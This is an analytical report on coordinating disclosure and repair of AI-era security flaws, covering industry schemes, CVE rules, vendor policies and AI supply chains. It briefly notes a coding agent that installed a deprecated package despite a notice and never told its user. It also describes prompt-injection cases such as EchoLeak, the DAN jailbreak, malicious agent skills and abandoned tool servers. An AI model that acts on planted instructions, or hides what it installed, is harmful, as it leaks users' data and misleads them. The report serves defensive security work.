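IT-ISAC, the information sharing centre for technology companies, opposes the White House's plan for a separate AI-ISAC. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, like phishing, which has no special centre of its own. Existing centres look at all the threats their members face and can advise on which to deal with first. IT-ISAC already has forums for AI threats, and a national council connects it with the centres for other sectors. IT-ISAC adds that the government can already share any intelligence it has about AI threats.

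IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre might compete with it for members, but its last point is hard to answer. The comparison with phishing works less well for attacks on AI products. A bank's sharing centre knows a great deal about how criminals deceive bank staff, but the vendor of the bank's AI agent may be the only company that can see the same attack reaching hospitals and shops.

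Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was "doing a great job" and that government had no need to step in. He was objecting to the creation of a new body. Congress had already given CISA the job of raising awareness of vulnerabilities, so he wants the government to restaff the agency and rebuild its relationships with companies. Corridor is a founding member of Athena, one of the private schemes.

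### How the schemes of 2026 work

The new schemes mostly deal with flaws in ordinary software that AI models have found. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, to search their own systems for vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries in June. The company estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people.

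After a vulnerability is found, a project's maintainers often fix only the latest version of their software, but a business may run an old version because upgrading could break its systems. Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, uses engineers and AI tools to write the fix into the old version, and subscribers download the repaired package. Red Hat also offers a more selective service, Lightwell Clearinghouse, in which participants can submit vulnerabilities and request fixes under an embargo.

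Athena, run by the software security company Chainguard, pools findings from its members. Suppose a bank's AI model finds a flaw in the library that the retailer's agent uses. Chainguard's *Expanding Athena* describes what would follow:

1. The bank submits the flaw through an encrypted portal, and Athena checks whether another member has already found it.
2. Athena traces where else the same mistake appears and builds a fix in secret.
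3. Security companies in the coalition receive the details early, so they can block attacks on their customers' networks and devices.
4. Athena hands the finding to Akrites, which works with the library's maintainer to publish a permanent fix.

In June, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, launched a response team called Akrites with large technology companies, banks and frontier developers. Akrites also handles flaws that don't come through Athena. According to its website, quoted by David Wheeler (2026) in the same developer discussion, one vulnerability in a popular library can be "described five different ways from five reporters in one week". Francis Perron (2026), who directs Akrites, told the developers that the team would normally confirm a flaw, merge duplicate reports and prepare a patch before disclosing anything. He also promised to try to involve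 maintainers early in writing the fixes.

The Open Secure AI Alliance shares tools more than reports of flaws. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists contributions such as a file format that stores a model without letting it run hidden code, and a way for agents to prove their identity to other software. The alliance also promotes AI models that anyone can download and run. As an example, NVIDIA cites an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Closed AI tools blocked Hugging Face's investigation because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face used a downloadable model to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the intruder.

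| Scheme | Who may join | Who pays | Fixes reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Anthropic gives up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations; participants then pay for use | 75 serious open-source flaws by May | Anthropic |
| Lightwell | Subscribers; the Clearinghouse began with financial firms only | Subscribers, with a $5 billion commitment from IBM and Red Hat | More than 6,500 repaired packages at launch | Red Hat |
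| Athena | Organisations that submit flaws, and companies that can block attacks or install fixes at scale | Chainguard runs it, and members contribute findings and protection | 2,000 patches across 500 projects at launch | Help Net Security |
| Akrites | Organisations that contribute engineers or money | Members, with seed money from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund | None announced at launch | Linux Foundation |
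| Open Secure AI Alliance | Organisations that apply to join | Members contribute their own tools | It reports tools, not a count of fixes | NVIDIA |

Access to Anthropic's models has since widened. On 6 October, Glasswing members began moving into the *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which security professionals with a paid account can apply to join. A small security consultancy could now qualify, but the program would be of little use to a retailer without security staff.

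### More flaws than maintainers can fix

By 2 November, Anthropic's search of open-source software had found 37,966 possible flaws, according to the company's public dashboard. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, most of them without outside review, and maintainers had patched 629, or about one in eight.

Maintainers will need time to work through recent reports. In May, Anthropic said that some had asked it to slow down because they couldn't design patches fast enough. Companies that search their own code have an easier job. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Industry coordination seems to work best when the company that finds a flaw also employs the people who can repair it, which is seldom true of free libraries shared by thousands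 of products.

The figures also come from the companies that run the schemes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws when its detailed public ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, so delay may explain part of the gap. Garrity, whose employer sells vulnerability data, also found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical in severity, and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. Inflated ratings waste the time of volunteers deciding what to fix first.

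The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withholds details and expects people to trust it. Some secrecy is unavoidable while flaws remain unpatched. But no public auditor has a right to examine the private schemes the way government auditors examined CISA's automated sharing service.

### Firms outside the membership

Suppose the bank in Athena and the mid-sized retailer both depend on the flawed library. The bank can install a repaired version before the public learns of the flaw, but the retailer can't. Chainguard's *Everything we announced during AI Readiness Innovation Week* advertises this early access as a benefit to members. Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* reports that when Athena launched with the 2,000 patches, the first coordinated disclosures were still about a month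 away.

Once the fix becomes public, attackers can study it to find the flaw. The bank is already safe by then, but the retailer has to wait for its vendor to issue an update. The retailer could buy a Lightwell subscription, but the vendor controls the agent's code and would still have to use the repaired packages. A vendor with 15 employees may have no engineer to spare for Akrites either.

Large competitors do cooperate. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all support Akrites. But the company that runs a scheme can decide which rivals to admit, and rivals may prefer to stay out. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not members when the alliance launched, and NVIDIA's much longer list of partners still omits them. The alliance asks governments not to impose blanket restrictions on open models, while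 those three companies are best known for closed ones.

Public bodies and foreign vendors have uneven access to industry-run programmes. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push with Project Glasswing Expansion* reports that NATO and ENISA are among Glasswing's members. Red Hat planned to open Lightwell Clearinghouse to governments only in a later phase. A town council is unlikely to qualify for either. Sweden's Ericsson and Britain's Vodafone helped to found Akrites. No Chinese company is on its founding list, although Chinese manufacturers also build products on widely used open-source code.

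Maintainers can feel excluded too, even from work on their own projects. Yves-Alexis Perez (2026), asking for evidence in the same discussion, quoted a message from the developer Eli Schwartz. Schwartz complained that Akrites would take over projects that didn't fix their software quickly enough, after companies had failed to fund them for 20 years. Wheeler, who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that it would take over only where a critical package had no active maintainer. His reply didn't address the complaint about funding, though AI companies have begun to contribute money. In March, a Linux Foundation announcement (2026) listed $12.5 million in open-source security grants from seven donors, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

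### Fixes to shared code

Supporters argue, with good reason, that industry-run coordination also helps organizations that never join, because fixes to open-source libraries reach them too. Chainguard points out that the libraries used by the largest banks are also used by rural water plants and hospitals with one overworked IT person. Akrites sends its fixes back to the original projects, as Red Hat does with Lightwell's. A hospital can then benefit through an ordinary software update, which is an advantage over government warnings that need staff to interpret them.

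The benefit still depends on somebody accepting the fix and somebody else installing it. Chainguard says only about 6 per cent of one major programme's findings reach the original projects, and estimates that even well-run disclosure might reach half of projects at best. When Akrites steps in for a missing maintainer, it promises fixes to the latest version, so a business stuck on an old version may need a paid service such as Lightwell.

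Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw in the latest version without knowing it was dangerous. The flaw may then never get a CVE number, and most scanning tools won't warn people who run older copies. Athena publishes machine-readable records of these flaws in another format, so outsiders can benefit if their tools read that format.

Jonathan Corbet, a journalist who covers Linux, questioned on social media whether embargoes still make sense, for much the same reason that Anthropic gave for shortening its own. If attackers already know about a flaw, every extra week of secrecy protects members and leaves everyone else exposed. But publishing before a patch exists would expose members as well, so his point supports short embargoes better than it supports having none.

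Fixing shared code doesn't correct mistakes in a particular customer's system. Updating a library wouldn't stop the retailer's agent from emailing strangers, but sector centres could at least warn other businesses about the mistake. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group of large companies, exchanges information with those centres and published advice on AI-driven threats in November. It also added leaders from six more sectors, including healthcare and food and agriculture.

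### The role left to government

Private schemes still need the state to provide some legal protections. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advises companies considering joining one to look first to the protections of CISA 2015. If that law lapses, members may have to rely on their contracts, which can't exempt them from antitrust law.

Governments also know things that companies don't, such as which industries a foreign intelligence service is targeting. IT-ISAC wants them to share this information through existing information-sharing centres. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that informing people about a vulnerability and what to do about it is a "really important role for the government". An agency with enough staff can do this for small businesses that private schemes have little reason to recruit.

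Anthropic suggests that work like Glasswing might eventually be best run by an independent body of companies and governments. Such a body could set common rules for admission and publish audited figures. Governments could also grant a scheme legal protection only if it set a time limit that stopped members from keeping a finished fix to themselves for months.

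## Which AI flaws can be reported and fixed like software vulnerabilities

Athena and Akrites can promise a fix for a shared library because engineers can correct its source code. The other approaches also depend on flaws being fixable. A legal duty to repair a product makes sense only if the vendor knows how to repair it. An embargo on a researcher's report protects customers only if a fix arrives before the embargo ends, and a company that shares a warning would like to say which versions are safe. Some AI flaws can be handled exactly like software flaws, but others have little in common with them.

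The idea of handling AI flaws like software vulnerabilities dates back to at least November 2021, when Dempsey and Grotto's *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* recommended that disclosure policies cover training data, algorithms and models. The paper distinguished remediation, which removes a flaw, from mitigation, which makes an attack less likely or less damaging and can mean not deploying the system at all. Since then, much of the difficulty has been with flaws that companies can mitigate but not remove.

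### Four assumptions behind disclosure

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a report describes one identifiable defect, that one organisation owns the defective part and can write a patch, and that somebody can test the patch.

Programmers can usually trace an ordinary bug to specific lines of code, but Musser and colleagues attribute AI flaws mostly to the interaction between a model's training data and its training method, so there may be no faulty line to find. People may also disagree about whether a flaw exists. For example, sunglasses make it harder for a facial recognition system to identify someone, but most people who wear them aren't attacking the system.

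When the same weakness appears in many models, it becomes unclear who should fix it. Dempsey and Grotto cite an experiment in which researchers changed one pixel in each test image and reported fooling three image recognition models on 69, 72 and 64 per cent of the images. If three companies had been selling those models, a report to only one would have left the other two companies' customers exposed.

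Retraining is the closest equivalent to a software patch for a model, but it can make the model worse at its normal work and may leave the weakness in place. Musser and colleagues therefore expect companies to be more willing to keep running systems with known flaws. A company that hosts a model can also replace it overnight for unrelated reasons, without giving customers a new version number. If a reported attack stops working, the researcher can't tell whether somebody fixed the flaw or an update happened to disrupt the attack.

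Testing a fix is also harder because a model's answers vary. Suppose an attack works one time in ten. A tester who tries it ten times after a useless fix still has a 35 per cent chance of seeing no successes. She needs 29 failed attempts in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent. For an attack that works one time in a hundred, she needs 299, and those attempts test only one wording of the attack.

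### Bugs in code, in assembled systems and in models

An ordinary bug in the connector between AI tools and Salesforce could disclose an access token, and all four assumptions hold for it. The bug was in the connector's code, the maintainers could fix it, and customers can remove it by installing version 0.1.10 or later.

Most publicly recorded flaws in AI software seem to be conventional software vulnerabilities. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined security advisories on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, and found mainly long-established weaknesses, such as software that lets an attacker's text run as a command. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) also found that most flaws in software built around language models are conventional. These counts probably understate flaws in the models themselves, because maintainers publish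 advisories about code they can change.

Some flaws arise from the way an AI system's model, data and tools work together. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents, had such a flaw. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and pass internal information to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the security firm Aim Security told Microsoft about the problem in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and the flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft said that customers didn't need to do anything and that it had no evidence of an attack.

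The problem lay partly in the model, which followed an outsider's instructions. But the surrounding software also allowed the data to leak, and Microsoft could fix that without fixing the model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* looked separately at flaws in which a model is part of the attack path. Weaknesses that let an attacker inject or run commands made up 65.9 per cent of them, and they were rated critical more often than conventional software flaws.

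Other flaws are in the model alone. In the "DAN" jailbreak, which Reddy and Gujral also mention, users got ChatGPT past its content rules by asking it to play a character. They needed no faulty library, email account or database. OpenAI could train later models to resist that prompt, but it had no line of code to correct, and users could keep trying other prompts.

### What CVE numbers and severity scores can express

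The CVE Program revised its rules in 2024 to cover any type of technology, including cloud services and AI (CVE Program workshop notes, 2024). A supplier authorised to issue CVE numbers for its own products gets the first chance to do so, within time limits.

The revision allowed AI flaws to receive CVE numbers but did not settle which behaviours count as flaws. In January 2025, the CVE Program (2025) reported that its AI working group's survey on which cases deserve a number had produced "surprisingly mixed results". By October the group had drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and bugs in how model files are loaded. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record the group's view that most problems arise in applications, not in the models.

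In practice, the three groups fare roughly as follows.

| Flaw | CVE number? | What a customer can learn from the record | What the severity score may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug in AI software | Yes | Which versions to replace | Little that is special to AI |
| Flaw of an assembled system that customers install | Usually, if it is in the product and not in one customer's settings | Which versions to replace | How often the attack works, and what the customer has connected |
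| Flaw of an assembled system that the supplier hosts | Sometimes | That the flaw existed, and perhaps that the supplier has fixed it | The same, and whether anybody still needs to act |
| Flaw of the model alone | Seldom | Usually there is no record | Harmful or false answers, which may breach no security rule |

Even when the attack is the same, version numbers make it much easier for administrators to act on a vulnerability record. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, from Luxembourg's incident response centre, includes a flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing code, that could let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private discussion. The record lists the affected versions, beginning with 16.0, and the three releases that fix them, so an administrator can check in a minute whether to update. The Copilot record held by GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, lists no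 version and tags the product as an exclusively hosted service.

The Copilot record also carries two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US government's vulnerability database. Both assessors agreed that anyone could attack over the network, without a password or any action by the victim, and that the loss of confidentiality was serious. Microsoft also judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component, which raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and that the flaw had a small effect on data integrity, which raises it to 9.3. The first of these two judgements is hard to make for an AI assistant, because it depends on whether the emails and documents that Copilot reads count as part of Copilot.

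Neither score includes the share of attempts that succeed. The record also gives an automated forecast of the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw. In November 2026 that probability was still about 7 per cent, higher than for 94 per cent of catalogued flaws, although Microsoft had finished its fix 18 months earlier. A business that ranked its work by that forecast would spend time on a flaw it could do nothing about.

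Anyone who searches public records for prompt injections will miss some. GitLab's flaw is filed under a class of weakness made for prompts, and Microsoft's under a much older class for general injection. According to CIRCL's guidance on the newer class, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in outside material may belong elsewhere. GitHub's advisories have no field to show that a model was involved, so *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* had to sort them by hand. For *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built AI agents to sort entries in the CVE list.

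Microsoft has continued to assign CVE numbers to flaws in its hosted assistant. Its 2026 advisory, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, again requires no action from customers. Such a record still has some value because a customer can ask the supplier what happened before the fix.

The main change under trial in 2026 is to who may issue CVE numbers. In April CISA said that AI companies should play a bigger part in the CVE Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let frontier developers number flaws that they find in other people's products. A supplier without a numbering authority can choose one, and the AI company may issue the number itself if nobody else has done so after 72 hours. The pilot adds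 to the existing rules and leaves them in place, so it doesn't settle whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. More than 700 people registered for a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July 2026, but the discussion produced no clear consensus on how far the programme should change.

### Why prompt injection may be limited but not removed

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre set out its fullest argument about prompt injection in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack that troubled websites for years. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by telling the database in advance which part of a request is the command, so that it treats whatever a visitor types as data.

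A language model has no equivalent division, as the centre suggested in 2023. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, whether that came from the vendor, the customer or a stranger. Developers can mark outside text or train a model to give it less weight, but the underlying technology still lacks the distinction. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection the way good programming eliminates SQL injection.

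David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an attacker can trick into using powers the attacker lacks. If developers can't prevent this, they can give the model fewer powers. He recommends a rule that two engineers worked out in an online discussion: when a model reads text from somebody, its powers should drop to that person's. While reading a customer's message, the retailer's agent could then look up only that customer's orders, so a successful injection would show the attacker only his own purchases. Ordinary code must enforce the limit, because a tricked model can't be relied on to restrain itself.

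The same argument reduces the value of some fixes vendors might offer. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A filter that blocks the wording of last week's attack is still worth installing, but it mostly just delays attackers. He also advises companies to log a model's failed attempts to use its tools, because attackers usually need several tries to perfect an attack. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong technology for the job if a business can't tolerate the remaining risk.

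David C reasons from how models work and doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. Better training could make successful attacks rare, though not impossible. That would help most where each attempt takes a lot of resources or is easy to notice, and less where an attacker can easily try again. Limiting what the agent can do protects better against repeated attempts but makes the product less useful. Reddy and Gujral point out that an assistant barred from using outside emails will sometimes ignore information its user needs.

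### A report about the retailer's agent

Suppose a researcher opens two accounts with the retailer. From one, she sends the customer-service agent a message that makes it reveal an order placed from the other. She reports this to the retailer, the only company whose name she can see. If everyone cooperates, the report could be passed on as follows.

| Who receives it | What they can do | Whom they should tell |
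|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Switch off order look-ups the same day, and search old conversations for similar messages | The vendor; also affected customers and the data protection authority if the logs show a real leak |
| Vendor | Repeat the attack on a test copy, measure how often it works, and change the product so that it checks who is asking | The integrator, and every business with the same product |
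| Integrator | Replace a database login that opens every order with one that opens only the current customer's | Other clients for whom it used the same design |
| Provider of the customer database | Offer narrower logins, and look for unusual requests made with the retailer's login | Its other customers, if its own default settings were unsafe |
| Frontier developer | Train or filter the model against the message | Other vendors that use the model, and perhaps rival developers, if the message works widely |
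| Library maintainer | Correct the library, if it mixed up the two customers' sessions | Everybody who uses the library, through an advisory |

The report could stall at any row of the table. The retailer's support staff may treat it as a complaint about one order, or the integrator may have finished its contract. At the CVE forum in July 2026, Daniel Larson of CISA said that reports were becoming harder to route when they concerned components or abandoned projects with no clear owner. Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said that a large company can struggle to find the right team even within its own organisation.

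The integrator's change matters most here because, even if the frontier developer trained its model to refuse this message, the agent would still have a login that opens every order. The developer should still hear about the flaw, because the message may work on other products.

Sending an urgent warning to everyone who uses the same model would also be wasteful, because some users, such as a company that uses it to summarise public news, have no order data to leak. The frontier developer knows which companies pay for its model but often not what they have connected to it, so it can send only a general notice. The vendor and the integrator know which customers have a similar agent with access to order data, so they should warn those customers directly and name the setting to check.

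Whether the flaw gets a CVE number depends on where the fault is. If the vendor shipped the agent with unsafe access by default, the flaw is in the vendor's product, and a number would help its customers find it. If the integrator chose the access for this retailer alone, a public number would help almost nobody, and the integrator's other clients would have to rely on a private warning. The researcher can't know which of these she has found until somebody diagnoses the flaw.

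### How vendors treat reports of AI flaws

Many vendors provide no channel for such reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI. They found no reporting channel at 36 per cent of them, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that provide models, only 8 per cent lacked a channel. The sample leaves out businesses that only put a chatbot on their website, so it would not include the retailer.

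Among vendors that did mention AI, whether they accepted a report depended heavily on how their policy described the flaw. They accepted reports of unauthorised access to data in all nine cases where it was mentioned, and reports of prompt injection in ten of 14. They accepted jailbreaks in only three of 11 cases and false answers in one of seven. The retailer's researcher would therefore do better to title her report "one customer can read another's orders" than "jailbreak of your AI agent", although both could describe the same test.

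Vendors often exclude AI flaws from bounties because the flaws don't fit the assumptions behind software vulnerability reporting. Meta excluded behaviour that researchers couldn't reproduce consistently. OpenAI said that some model problems "cannot be fixed directly". Google noted that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. These are fair reasons not to pay a bounty, but researchers still need to know where else to send serious reports. Eight vendors, including OpenAI, offered a separate form or address for AI problems, with no reward. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal on flaw reporting, also finds that bounty programmes often exclude harmful content and misuse.

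Piao and colleagues studied what vendors promise in their policies, which may differ from what they do. For example, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has fixed a prompt injection although its policy never mentioned AI. The policies studied date from August 2025 or earlier, before OpenAI began paying for some safety reports in March 2026.

There is less direct evidence about what happens to reports. Piao and colleagues describe how Boucher and colleagues found that several companies' language models could be misled by a change to a text's encoding that readers couldn't see. Boucher and colleagues reported the flaw to the companies but got little response, and most of the companies didn't fix it at the time. Because the flaw affected several suppliers, each could regard it as another supplier's responsibility. The Copilot case went better, but it involved one product and a supplier with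 a large security team.

Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors that build on someone else's model should either forward relevant reports to the model's provider or say publicly which AI services they use and where to report flaws in them. Either step would leave the retailer's researcher with less guessing about where to send a report.

### Extending CVE, building a register or reporting incidents

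One argument for extending CVE to AI is that scanners, suppliers and security teams already rely on its numbers. CVE works well for ordinary bugs and for many flaws in assembled systems, and the dispute is mostly about using it for flaws in models.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most CVEs proposed for models concern the software around the model (such as software that runs malicious code when it loads a model file), tampering in the supply chain, or statistical behaviour common to all models (such as memorising training data). NVIDIA would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for a CVE to help users find and fix it. It thinks the answer to both is nearly always no. It makes a possible exception for a model that an attacker has poisoned,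 because users can identify that file and stop using it.

NVIDIA publishes AI models, so it has an interest in keeping CVE numbers off them. Its argument is still sound for jailbreaks that affect every model, since an entry recording that models can be tricked gives nobody anything to install. It is less convincing when models differ a great deal. If one release reveals private training data ten times as often as its successor, a business still using the older release would want to know, even though both have the weakness. Published test results would show that difference better than a yes-or-no entry in a catalogue.

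Flaws that CVE leaves out could go in a separate register, such as the existing AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), AVID gives each flaw its own number and provides a common vocabulary for describing AI risks. It had 40 public entries, all from 2022 and 2023, and did not cover flaws in deployment or operation, which would include the retailer's problem. The CVE list gained 48,171 entries in 2025, according to a count reported in Infosecurity Magazine. The totals aren't directly comparable because CVE covers all software, but AVID's record suggests that a good classification won't attract reports unless vendors and security tools use it.

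Reports of harmful behaviour that involves no attacker and has no patch could instead go to bodies that handle safety incidents. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of publicly reported AI incidents involving vendors in their study, yet only 5 per cent of vendors accepted such problems as vulnerability reports. (Journalists and the public supply most of those incidents, so harms that make news are overrepresented.) Piao and colleagues want vendors to track trends in these problems and share data with outside researchers, though not to treat all of them as vulnerabilities.

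Investigating an incident can also provide information that a CVE record doesn't. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses the Copilot flaw as an example. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for its user's request, or had recognised the text as malicious and complied anyway. To judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate, they would need documentation of Copilot's defences and a log of the changes. The weakness of incident reporting is that it usually begins after harm, whereas Aim Security reported the Copilot flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it.

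A government can use different approaches for different flaws. It could ask suppliers to assign identification numbers to flaws in their products, including hosted ones, and to warn customers whose settings expose them. Security teams and safety teams could both receive the same finding in the standard report that Longpre and colleagues proposed. For a flaw in the model alone, a regulator can't sensibly demand a patch, but it could require the developer to report how often the attack succeeded before and after each change, and how many attempts and wordings it tested.

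## What buyers can learn about the components of an AI product

The vendor and the integrator can warn customers directly because they know what they built. Many other warnings are public, and each business has to work out whether it has the faulty part. Suppose a security agency announces a dangerous flaw in version 2.3 of a message-passing library. The retailer's agent may contain that library, but the retailer bought the agent as one product, and the contract doesn't list the agent's components. The retailer can ask its vendor, who may have to ask the integrator. Until it gets an answer, the retailer doesn't know whether to switch the agent off.

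Makers of ordinary software disclose a program's components in a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list. AI products also contain things other than programs, and some of these are added long after the vendor has written the list.

### Parts that load while the agent runs

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces, so a buyer who wants to judge a model needs to know what data it was trained on. Companies often fine-tune existing models, which means training them further, and the resulting model can keep the original's flaws under a new name. If the developer hosts the model, the customer never has a copy of the weights, and the developer can replace the model without notice.

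Agents also gain components during use, such as skills and tool servers. A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that tells an agent how to do a task. A tool server is a program that lets an agent operate other software, such as email. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic created.

Tool servers often hold the user's login details, so a bad one can do a lot of damage. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an administrator's workstation at the security firm Corelight, where tool servers connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall, over 1,600 times in one week. Skills carry a similar risk. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates a skill from the agent's own authority, so a malicious skill can use everything the agent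 can reach.

A vendor can list the components it ships, but it can't list a skill that one of the retailer's employees adds in March or a tool server that an agent chooses on its own.

### From a hijacked package to abandoned tool servers

The PyTorch case, which CISA works through in its AI Playbook, involved ordinary code. Test versions of PyTorch relied on a package called torchtriton. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public code repository, and the installer fetched it instead of the real one. SC Media reports more than 2,300 downloads. According to the security firm Wiz (2022), the package collected files and system information and sent them to an outside server. The package's creator claimed to have meant no harm and to have deleted the data, but the victims had no way to check this.

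The malicious package reached users from 25 December 2022. PyTorch's maintainers learned of it on the afternoon of 30 December, according to Vumetric's *PyTorch Machine Learning Framework Compromised with Malicious Dependency* (2023). In a notice dated 31 December, *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022* (2022), the PyTorch Foundation told anyone who had installed a Linux test version in that period to remove it. The maintainers warned people quickly once they knew, but a public notice helps only users who know they have the package.

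ClawHub is a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. In early February 2026 the security firm Koi checked all 2,857 skills there and found that 341 were malicious. By 16 February Koi's count had more than doubled to 824, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12 per cent to about 8 per cent.

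In the first batch, 335 of the 341 skills came with professional-looking documentation with instructions to first install another program, which stole passwords and other data. Another skill had its attack hidden around line 180 of otherwise working code, so the attack ran only when somebody used the skill as intended. Koi gave ClawHub's security team a full list for removal, but does not report how soon the skills were removed or whether anyone contacted the people who had installed them.

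Other security firms got different figures. Snyk (2026) reported critical flaws in about 13 per cent of the skills it studied, and Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender estimate that about 17 per cent of early OpenClaw skills were malicious. The firms counted different things at different times, and they sell security products, so the true share is uncertain. But Koi published the names of the 341 skills in its first batch, so the basic finding is easy to check.

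Agents can also install unsafe parts when no attacker is involved. When a developer asks a coding agent to connect to a service, the agent has to choose a package. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that agents from several companies chose tool servers that Anthropic had published as examples and no longer maintained. Glow Labs, which found the problem, studied transcripts of sessions in which a coding agent had installed or suggested an abandoned server. In 98 per cent of them, the agent had apparently taken the name from the model's training data. Glow looked only at sessions where this had gone wrong, so its figure doesn't show how often agents choose abandoned servers. The abandoned packages that Glow counted had been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, though one user can account for many downloads.

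Glow found four serious flaws in these servers. The worst would let an attacker use prompt injection to run any command on the developer's computer. The maintainers closed Glow's report as out of scope because they had archived the server in May 2025, about 18 months before the findings became public. They said they would consider marking the package as deprecated, but that may not be enough. In one session, an agent looked up a package, got a deprecation notice, installed it anyway and never told the user. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* had already described a data leak in another abandoned Anthropic server, for the messaging service Slack.

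In April 2026 OX Security, another security firm, announced a flaw in the official software kits for building MCP products. A program that uses a kit can start a tool server by running a command. An outsider who can choose that command can run anything on the computer, even if no server starts. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports more than 150 million downloads of the affected software. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that the researchers ran commands on six live services belonging to companies.

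OX began this research in November 2025 and made more than 30 disclosures. Xakep's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026) reports that ten flaws in products such as LiteLLM and LangFlow got CVE numbers, but only three had patches by late April. OX also submitted a harmless test server, built to imitate an attack, to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it.

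Anthropic declined to change the kits. It told OX that this was expected behaviour, because the user has to approve the change that makes the attack possible, and it added a caution to its security policy. OX replied that one change to the protocol would protect everybody who builds on it, and that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover the danger. Many established products have the same mistake, which supports OX's argument.

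Nobody had tampered with the kits, but attackers do target packages of this type. According to Help Net Security, a self-spreading program on PyPI attacked MCP-themed packages in June 2026 and targeted the keys to AI coding assistants.

### What an AI bill of materials contains

In May 2026 CISA and the cybersecurity agencies of the other G7 countries, working with the European Commission, published guidance on what an AI bill of materials should contain. The guidance sets out 50 fields in seven groups (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). One group describes the bill of materials itself, including who wrote it, when, with what tool and at what stage of development. The other six cover the system as a whole and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance.

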